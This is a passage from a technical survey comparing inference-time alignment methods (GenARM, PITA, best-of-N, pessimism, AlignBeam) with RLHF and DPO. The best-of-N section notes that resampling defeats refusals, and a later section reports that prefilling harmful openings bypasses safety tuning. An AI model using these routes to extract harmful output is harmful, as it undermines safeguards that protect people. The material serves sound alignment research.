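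The evidence on trained prefix scorers is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding raised Qwen's average reward on both datasets, though by less than ARGS did. It failed with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the best gain was 0.06 points even though they tried two reward models, several scorer architectures, a range of learning rates and twice as much training data. They suspect that the scorer didn't generalize from the training prompts to the test prompts.

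Chittepu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Llama 3.2 3B, with Controlled Decoding ahead of ARGS and PARGS. Their test is more informative because it includes an RLHF baseline, Safe RLHF, which trains the model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm and limits the average harm. When other reward models judged the responses to 1,024 prompts, all three token-level methods were less helpful and less harmful than the supervised model they started from. GPT-4o-mini rated Controlled Decoding much more favorably, but its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the reward models), so it may have counted harmlessness twice. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both the reward models and GPT-4o-mini.

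Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of Controlled Decoding because no public code existed, and a different implementation might have done better. But the two groups' results differ so much that training a reliable prefix scorer seems harder than the theory implies.

### GenARM: a reward for every token

GenARM builds the token scores into the reward model. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as the log probability that a second language model, $\pi_r$, gives it:

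$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Every token then has a score of its own, and the scores add up to the reward for the whole response. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and nearly the ordinary reward-model loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

This is DPO's loss without the reference model. The constant $\beta_r$ sets the scale of the scores. After training on harmlessness preferences, the model gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a harmless answer and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful one.

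To generate text, GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales:

$$\pi(t) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(t)\, \pi_r(t)^{1/\beta}.$$

GenARM uses the same multiplication as Lu and colleagues, but its reward model is trained without the large model, so a developer can attach it to any model with the same vocabulary. One pass through each model scores the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS needs a separate reward score for every candidate token.

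Requiring a reward to be a log probability looks restrictive, but Xu and colleagues prove that it loses nothing for complete responses. Take any reward function $r$ and define

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}.$$

This is the log probability of $y$ under a valid distribution. It differs from $r$ only by an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt, so it gives the same preferences and RLHF solution.

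The proof doesn't make the token-by-token rule exact, however. A perfectly trained $\pi_r$ scores a token by adding up exp(reward) over all possible continuations, counting each one equally, whereas V weights them by how likely the large model is to write them. Suppose the large model is equally likely to choose token A or B, and each can lead to a good ending (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0). The large model reaches the good ending 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent after B. With β and $\beta_r$ both equal to 1, the exact rule gives A a probability of 0.68. GenARM's reward model scores A and B equally, because the same endings are possible after both, so each keeps a probability of 0.5. The average reward is 0.60 with GenARM and 0.73 with the exact rule.

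Real reward models start as language models and are trained on sensible text, which probably reduces the error. The error still comes from training the reward model without reference to the model it will steer, and proxy-tuning has much the same weakness.

### GenARM against DPO

Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM on LLaMA 7B, using a general dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts with those of a DPO model:

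| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer Q* | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

GenARM won 65.3 percent of its direct comparisons with ARGS and lost 26.4 percent. This large margin supports the criticism of scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model. GenARM's 2.9-point lead over DPO means little, because its standard error is more than 5 points with 300 prompts.

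The DPO baseline may also have been weak. Xu and colleagues trained it with LoRA for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0005 and report no search for a better rate. In the same paper, they fully fine-tuned a reward model at 0.0000005, a thousandth of that rate. The best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning usually differ by a factor of only about ten. The models and datasets were different, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake. They also trained GenARM's reward model at the same high rate with a very similar loss, so a bad rate could have hurt both methods.

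Tulu 2, a family of open models with released supervised and DPO versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, provided a better baseline for larger models. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B reward model and used it to steer all three supervised versions. They compared the outputs with those of the supervised 7B model on AlpacaEval 2. GenARM beat the released DPO model at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the supervised and DPO models.

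With GPT-4 as the opponent, GenARM matched DPO at 7B and 13B, but at 70B it closed only about 60 percent of the gap to DPO in length-corrected win rate and 50 percent in raw win rate. In head-to-head comparisons, it beat DPO at 7B and 13B and lost slightly at 70B. The Tulu developers trained these DPO models themselves, so GenARM's good results at the smaller sizes are less likely to be due to a badly tuned baseline.

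GenARM saves little training compute when the reward model is the same size as the model it steers. Its 7B reward model took about 4 percent longer to train than an ordinary one (12,162 seconds against 11,722). Training a 7B model with DPO is a similar job and leaves only one model to run afterward. GenARM makes more sense when the large model is too big to train, or when one reward model can steer several large models. However, the 70B results suggest it works less well as the difference in size grows.

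### LLMdoctor and the limits of a small guide

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss is built into GenARM because the large model ends up imitating the small reward model and can't do better than it. That is true when the guidance is very strong, since a small β makes $\pi_r$ dominate the product. At moderate strengths, the large model still influences the choice of token, and there is no obvious reason why performance should have a fixed ceiling. LLMdoctor multiplies the two models' probabilities in the same way, so any difference has to come from how it trains the small model.

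Their second objection is more convincing. GenARM learns from one preference per pair of responses and has to spread it over hundreds of tokens. Words such as "and" or "the" can pick up high scores just because they appeared in preferred responses. LLMdoctor tries to find the tokens that matter:

1. It prompts the large model in two ways, once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful.
2. For every token in the preference data, it measures how much the two prompts change the token's log probability. A large change marks the token as important.
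3. Important tokens get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses. All other tokens get zero.
4. A small model trains on these rewards. Its loss requires the probabilities to be consistent across every stretch of the response, so that stretches leading to higher rewards become likelier.

The third step is crude because it gives a negative reward to a polite phrase in a rejected response, even if that phrase was the best part. Still, LLMdoctor scored 61.0 percent against DPO, 62.1 percent against GenARM and 76.0 percent against ARGS on the same LLaMA 7B test, with GPT-4o as judge and ties counted as half a win. Without the loss that enforces consistency across stretches of text, its score against DPO fell to 53.2 percent.

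The lead over DPO at 7B is too large to be sampling noise, but the DPO baseline is more doubtful at that size. At 70B, the advantage over the released Tulu 2 DPO model nearly disappeared. A 7B guide gave the supervised 70B model a length-corrected win rate of 82.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.0 percent for DPO, a difference too small to separate the two with 805 prompts. The result is still better than GenARM's at this size, and it did not require training the 70B model.

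### Several objectives at once

Like the weighted offsets of Mitchell and colleagues, GenARM can shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. It trains one reward model per goal and gives each its own exponent:

$$\pi(t) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(t) \prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(t)^{\alpha_i/\beta}.$$

In this experiment, Xu and colleagues also compared GenARM with reinforcement learning, using PPO to train Alpaca 7B for various weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the responses to 500 prompts. GenARM achieved a similar range of trade-offs with only two trained reward models, whereas PPO needed a new run for each weighting. The researchers also steered a 65B model with the same 7B reward models, but lacked the resources for the matching PPO runs.

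With more goals, GenARM has to run more reward models at every token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single one that takes the user's weights as an input. It uses a variant of LoRA with a small extra matrix in the middle:

$$W' = W + s\,B\,M(\alpha)\,A.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale and $\alpha$ is the list of weights. Part of $M$ is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes the rest from $\alpha$. At rank 8, $M$ has 64 entries, so changing $\alpha$ takes little compute. For three goals, GenARM runs four models at each token and PARM runs two.

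Lin and colleagues say that $M$ makes the adapter more expressive, since it can combine every column of $B$ with every row of $A$. For any one user this gains nothing, because $BM$ is just another matrix of the same shape as $B$, but it lets different users share $B$ and $A$. Training on all the goals together should also help with conflicts between them, which aren't part of the training when each reward model is trained separately. Lin and colleagues report that PARM follows the requested weights more closely than GenARM and takes less compute to run.

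### PITA: preferences without a reward model

Fitting a reward model to preferences can introduce errors of its own. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, skip that step by training a small model to predict preferences directly. Since the difference between two rewards is the log odds of a preference, a response $y$ that beats some fixed response $y_0$ with probability $p$ has the reward

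$$r(y) = r(y_0) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

PITA sets $y_0$ to the continuation that the large model would write if it always chose its most likely token. Since $y_0$ is the same for every candidate token, its unknown reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so PITA only has to learn $p$. In each round of training, PITA stops a response at a random point, has the large model write several continuations and collects a preference between each one and $y_0$. The small model learns the average probability that a continuation from a given prefix is preferred to $y_0$. Using the log odds of that average is an approximation, because the exact rule averages the exponentials of the individual log odds.

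Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared it with Q#. Q# learns the whole distribution of rewards that can follow a prefix, so it can estimate V instead of the average reward.

| Method | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, majority of eight | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q#, told which answers are correct | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
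| Q#, with a learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

PITA performed nearly as well as the version of Q# that had access to the correct answers. With a learned reward model, Q# did worse than no steering, even though the reward model was trained on the full set of preferences. Bobbili and colleagues found that the reward model's quality depended heavily on the amount of training data, so a better one might have closed much of the gap. PITA also moved more than twice as far from the reference model as either version of Q#, and it hardly changed the majority vote. The preferences came from a language model and concerned mathematical solutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about human taste.

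The other test is a puzzle on which fine-tuning does badly. The model gets a list of connections that form several paths out of a central point, and has to write the path that ends at a given destination. Only the first step is hard, because the paths don't branch after it. GPT-2 models trained on this task learned to pick a first step at random and follow that path. With five paths, they were right 19.8 percent of the time. DPO lowered that to zero, and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 13.1 percent. Controlled Decoding reached 98.6 percent and PITA 99.7 percent.

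This task is ideal for prefix scoring because success depends on seeing where one token leads. The result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the DPO run ended far below its starting point and so isn't a strong baseline. Bobbili and colleagues attribute DPO's score of zero to a collapse in which the model stops giving the right path any probability.

### Too much reward, and capping it

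Raising 1/β gives the reward model more influence, but past some point the responses get worse. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In over-steering, the text degenerates so badly that even the reward falls. In over-optimization, which they call reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the quality drops.

A test of ARGS on Qwen3 8B showed over-optimization. The test used four steering strengths from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared the steered responses with those of the unsteered model. There was no sign of over-optimization at a strength of 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward rose, but the steered responses won or tied less than 40 percent of the comparisons, so they were clearly worse than the originals.

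Wang and colleagues reduced over-optimization by capping each token's reward. A cap of 5 lowered the reward scores, but GPT-4 judged the responses better at the higher strengths. With a cap of 2, over-optimization didn't appear at any strength they tried.

A cap on rewards can help by limiting how much steering changes the odds between tokens. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp($B$/β). At a strength (1/β) of 2, that factor is about 55 for a cap of 2 and about 22,000 for a cap of 5. With the lower cap, a token that is a thousand times less likely than another under the large model can't become the more likely of the two. This guarantee also requires a lower limit on rewards, but the experiment set only an upper limit.

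The drawback of a cap is that the reward model can no longer distinguish good tokens from excellent ones. In another test, capping barely changed the average reward for ARGS (3.29 against 3.26) but reduced it for Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the unsteered model's 2.95.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to assign rewards within the limits. They prove that, to maximize the average of the original reward, every response above a certain threshold should get $B$ and every response below it should get 0. The threshold is different for each prompt and equals the average reward that the steered model ends up with. In practice they use a smooth version,

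$$\tilde r = B\,\sigma\big(\alpha(r-m)\big),$$

where $m$ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the step is. This raised the averages in the same test to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for Controlled Decoding. Across six comparisons, GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as those from ordinary ARGS or Controlled Decoding about 67 percent of the time. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good methods would also score above 50 percent.

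The reward scores deserve some skepticism. Wang and colleagues had two reward models, UltraRM and one from the Skywork series, rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The two models disagreed on 40 percent of response pairs and chose the same best response for only 20 percent of prompts, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. A method that closely follows one of these models is bound to pick up preferences that the other lacks.

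RLHF over-optimizes for the same basic reason: the reward model becomes less accurate as responses move away from those it was trained on. Limiting the reward helps there too, and Wang and colleagues took the idea from earlier RLHF work by Fu and colleagues (2025). But token-level steering can fail earlier in the process. ARGS relies on scores for partial responses, which can be wrong even when the reward model would score the finished response correctly, whereas RLHF normally scores only finished responses.

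The other difference is that over-optimization is easier to undo with steering. In RLHF, it builds up during training and ends up in the weights, so a developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a larger β. With steering, the developer can lower the strength or the cap and try again immediately. Wang and colleagues didn't train an RLHF model on the same reward model, so their results can't show which approach gets more real improvement before quality starts to fall.

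## Generating several responses and keeping the best

Best-of-N generates N complete responses and keeps the one an ordinary reward model scores highest, so it doesn't have to score unfinished text. Only the reward model needs training. The large model can be available only through a provider's interface, because the method uses only its finished text. Best-of-N is also a strong baseline. In the Proxy-RLHF experiment, best-of-32 beat the proxy, DPO and full RLHF. The obvious drawback is having to generate N responses to get one, although developers can speed up the sampling or train a model to imitate the selected responses.

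### How far selection moves the model

Suppose every response to a prompt has a different score and none is very likely on its own. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of that density, and the win rate against a fresh response from the reference model is the average of $u$:

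$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| N | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the same is true of the win-rate formula. Both bounds are close when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. They are loose for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", because the model keeps giving the same answer and there is little to choose from. With only two equally likely responses, the KL cannot exceed 0.69 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), however large N is.

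The win rate also reflects only the reward model's scores. Best-of-32 would have a win rate of 97 percent even if those scores were random.

By that measure, it is hard to do better than best-of-32 for the same KL. If $u$ is the reward and β is set so that RLHF's exact solution is also 2.5 nats from the reference model, RLHF also wins 97.0 percent of comparisons, within a hundredth of a percentage point of best-of-32. Beirami and colleagues also analyze a rule that samples until a response scores above a set threshold. If one response in 32 passes, it needs 32 samples on average, like best-of-32. It wins 98.4 percent of comparisons but moves 3.5 nats from the reference model, so it gets more reward than best-of-32 for the same computation but less for the same KL.

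### RL spends more KL but can reach a higher score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-N with PPO in a setting where they could measure true quality cheaply. A 6B reward model from InstructGPT played the part of the human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized a 1.2B language model against the small ones, and checked the results with the large "gold" model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

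$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the small reward model. In both formulas the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, and for best-of-N the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold score for values up to 60,000.

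RL needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and more KL before over-optimization began. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-N always searches close to the reference model, while each RL update starts where the last one ended. They also warn against using KL to compare methods, since training can change a model in ways that add KL without affecting the reward. When they compared the methods by the small reward model's score instead, the curves looked much more alike. Best-of-N had the better gold score at first, but RL reached a higher peak.

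These PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though the researchers suspect this depends on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, and that the RL formula fits them too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

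### Responses the model almost never writes

Selection can only return something the model wrote. Suppose that just one response in 1,000 to some prompt is good. The chance that 32 samples include a good one is

$$1 - 0.999^{32} \approx 0.032.$$

In 97 percent of cases, none of the sampled responses is good, so even a perfect reward model can't select a good one. A 50 percent chance of getting at least one good response takes 693 samples, and a 95 percent chance takes 2,995.

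Sampling many responses also makes safety training easier to defeat. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, an attacker who draws 32 responses has a 28 percent chance of getting at least one that complies. Beirami and colleagues point out that this makes best-of-N an effective jailbreak when the reward favors harmful responses.

How well the reference model covers good responses is called coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it against a better policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match:

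$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A large C means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives the one-in-1,000 response, C is 1,000.

### Why a larger N can give worse answers

Raising N improves coverage of rare good responses, but it also makes the reward model's rare mistakes more likely to appear among the samples. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model gives it the top score. With 32 samples, such a response is selected about 3 percent of the time and does little damage. With 2,995 samples, it is selected 95 percent of the time.

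Huang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on a prompt, meaning the root mean square of its error over responses from the reference model. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent, that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$, and that N is larger than C by at least a logarithmic factor. The true reward of best-of-N then falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

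$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

As N grows, the first term, the risk of not having sampled a good response, shrinks, while the second, the damage from the reward model's errors, grows. The square root appears because best-of-N usually returns a response scoring in the top 1/N. If all of the reward model's error falls on those responses, the error there is $\sqrt{N}$ times the typical error, which is 5.7 times at N = 32 and 32 times at N = 1,024.

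This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which the loss does grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and with some reward models a larger N does no harm. Gao and colleagues show, for instance, that if the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising with N, only more slowly than the score. If the true reward falls instead, the reward model's errors are concentrated among the responses it scores highly.

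Accuracy can fall as N grows, even with recent reward models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Accuracy dropped while the reward kept rising, even though N went no higher than 48. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K with three language models, so a developer can't choose N by watching the reward score. Most of this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. Over-optimization of people's preferences is harder to measure, and studies of it, such as that of Gao and colleagues, generally use a second reward model as the judge.

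### Trusting high scores less

Best-of-N has only one setting, and N has to control both how widely to search and how far to trust the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, inference-time pessimism, aims at the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact solution to RLHF's problem with the KL penalty replaced by a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily. The main difference from RLHF's solution is that the multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponential can make a rare response about 22,000 times likelier, while the linear rule can make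 it at most 11 times likelier.

In practice, the method draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the responses one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Under the same assumptions about rewards and errors, and once N is large enough for the chosen $\eta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

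$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \eta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta}.$$

N does not appear in this guarantee, so drawing more samples can't push the result below it. With the best $\eta$, the total is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples and scores can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can't always match this, even with the ideal N. But the best $\eta$ depends on C and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

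The experiments are less decisive than the theory. Huang and colleagues compared the methods using four reward models and N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response from the reference model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
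| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only the first difference, for OASST on GSM8K, is clearly outside the margin of error. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best $\eta$ for each case but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that the methods performed so similarly because the answers are simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the selection rule.

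Soft best-of-N is a simpler remedy. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, this approaches RLHF's exact solution, whereas ordinary best-of-N puts increasing weight on the top score. In the two-response example from the first section, the good response has probability 0.2 under the reference model and 0.65 under the RLHF solution at β = 0.5. With eight samples, soft best-of-N returns it 55 percent of the time and ordinary best-of-N 83 percent. With 32 samples, the rate for ordinary best-of-N rises above 99.9 percent, which is better if the reward model ranks the two responses correctly and worse if it doesn't.

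Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how to set β in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. A single turning point makes the best setting easy to find if the developer has true scores for a sample of responses. They tested a 1.4B model with 44-million-parameter reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Soft best-of-N with a tuned β reached the peak true reward and stayed there as N grew. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

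Another approach lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that inference-time pessimism, which Block helped to develop, is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B with the OASST reward model, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

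| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus error | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Error alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Subtracting the error prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the dataset that supplied the network's training prompts. But on the other two tests, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary response. This suggests that the reward model made the selections worse on those tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much caution would help with a good reward model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead combines several reward models and calibrates their weights, which reduced over-optimization on mathematics and questions about images.

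### Selection against trained models

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) compares selection with a DPO model. Its selection method, Best-of-Nash, is different from best-of-N, though both are abbreviated BoN. A preference model compares every pair among N responses, which takes 2,016 comparisons for N = 64. The method then finds a mixture of responses that no single response beats on average, and samples from it. This can handle circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single reward score cannot represent.

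Llama 3 8B, after supervised training, summarized 100 Reddit posts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged each summary against a reference summary, in both orders. The supervised model had a win rate of 62.9 percent, counting draws as half a win. Best-of-Nash with 64 samples raised this to 73.5 percent, about level with a DPO version of the same model. However, with 100 prompts the margin of error is several points, and the DPO model had trained on two other datasets, not on summaries. Hosseini and colleagues excluded the DPO model from the comparison on those two datasets because its training would have given it an unfair advantage. That is reasonable for a test of general ability, but a developer choosing between the methods would normally train on the task at hand.

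The equilibrium calculation may not add much. Picking the response with the best average result against the others scored 72.5 percent on the same summaries. Both rules return the same response when one response beats all the others, which happened in 73.8 percent of the sets of 64 responses that the researchers checked. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, ordinary best-of-N with 128 samples and a 4B reward model raised the win rate from 47 to 64 percent, compared with 68 percent for Best-of-Nash.

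On the same dataset, they fine-tuned a 0.6B model with an RL method designed for pairwise preferences. Its win rate rose from 34.2 to 41.5 percent, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent with 64 samples from the model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned for a single pass at one learning rate, so a better run might have closed some of the gap.

Selection can even work without a reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, rank responses by how much a stated preference raises their probability. If a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games, the model computes each response's log probability with and without the remark about games. Apart from an optional discount on later tokens, the score is

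$$\log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{preference})}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is a log-ratio like the one in DPO and proxy-tuning, but its two sides use different prompts instead of different weights. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 16 samples and $\lambda = 20$, REAR raised the score for following explicit preferences from 67.0 to 74.1, compared with 69.0 for selection by the model's own written judgments. REAR also beat best-of-N with an 8B Skywork reward model on three of four tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not compare REAR with a model trained on the same preferences, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had already been through alignment training, so REAR is better seen as an addition to RLHF than a substitute.

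Coverage also limited REAR. When 100 turns of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question, the model's responses almost never reflected the preference, so choosing among them raised the score only from 4.0 to 5.6.

### What RL can reach

RL can learn from successes that best-of-N would almost never find, and it can apply what it learns to later prompts, whereas best-of-N uses the same unchanged model each time. Suppose a solution takes ten correct choices, and the reference model gets each one right half the time. It gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, so best-of-32 succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A training run with 320,000 responses, the size of the mathematics runs described earlier, would produce about 310 successes. If the model learns from them to make each choice correctly 90 percent of the time, a single response succeeds 35 percent of the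 time.

Hosseini and colleagues accept that fine-tuning remains necessary when the reference model gives good responses negligible probability. It is less clear how often RL overcomes this limit. In theory, RLHF's exact solution only reweights responses the reference model can already write, and the *DeepSeekMath* results from the first section are consistent with this.

The higher peak for RL in the experiments of Gao and colleagues is weak evidence for the opposite view. RL can produce better responses than selection did, as scored by the gold model, but the reference model might still have been able to write those responses, only very rarely. Best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion samples to match a trained model that is 20 nats from the reference, which is impractical even if every response is possible in principle.

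Direct tests have the same difficulty, because failed samples can't prove that a model's success rate is zero. If a trained model solves a problem and 1,000 samples from the reference model all fail, the reference model's success rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

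## Steering only part of a response

Most token-level steering methods adjust every token, although aligned and unaligned models would often choose the same token. If their differences cluster at a few positions, steering only at those positions should give most of the benefit. This approach works well for making a model refuse openly harmful requests, but much less well for disguised requests or for skills the large model lacks.

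### Where aligned and unaligned models differ

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a simple way to find where an aligned model's token choices differ from an unaligned model's. The aligned model writes a response, and at each position the unaligned model ranks the possible next tokens given the same text. A position counts as shifted if the aligned model's choice is not among the unaligned model's top three. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found that the unaligned model usually gives its top token a low probability at shifted positions. On mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but those included more than 80 percent of the shifted ones.

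This measure can overstate how similar the models are. The unaligned model is always given text the aligned model wrote, so it may predict the next word of a careful solution that it would never have started.

When refusing, a safety-tuned model differs from its untuned version mainly at the start of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1 percent of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even without safety training, a model usually finishes a refusal once it has begun one. The untuned Llama 2 7B responded harmfully to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot".

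The same is true of harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues began an aligned model's response with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50 percent. They attribute this to RLHF, because once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening during training and so is rarely penalized for continuing one.

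For cheap steering, these results suggest that a small aligned model might need to supply only the first few tokens of a refusal.

### AlignBeam

AlignBeam, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced in June, uses a small aligned model in this way, even if the large model has a different vocabulary. The small model is Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, and the large models in the main tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

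1. Take the small model's 50 likeliest first tokens, convert each to text, and look up that text in the large model's vocabulary. Drop any that don't match a single token (about 12 percent when the models come from different families).
2. Mix the two models' probabilities for each remaining token, using $\alpha\,p_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{large}}$ with α = 0.5, and rescale. Start three drafts with the three likeliest tokens.
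3. Extend each draft in the same way, always choosing the likeliest token, until it has six tokens.
4. Let the large model finish each draft alone. A judge, also Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, rates the drafts for harm, and the method returns the safest.

Suppose the small model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.02, while the large model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. After mixing, "I" has 0.45 and "Sure" has 0.31 before rescaling, so a refusal becomes the more likely start. A token outside the small model's top 50 gets zero probability, no matter how high its probability is under the large model.

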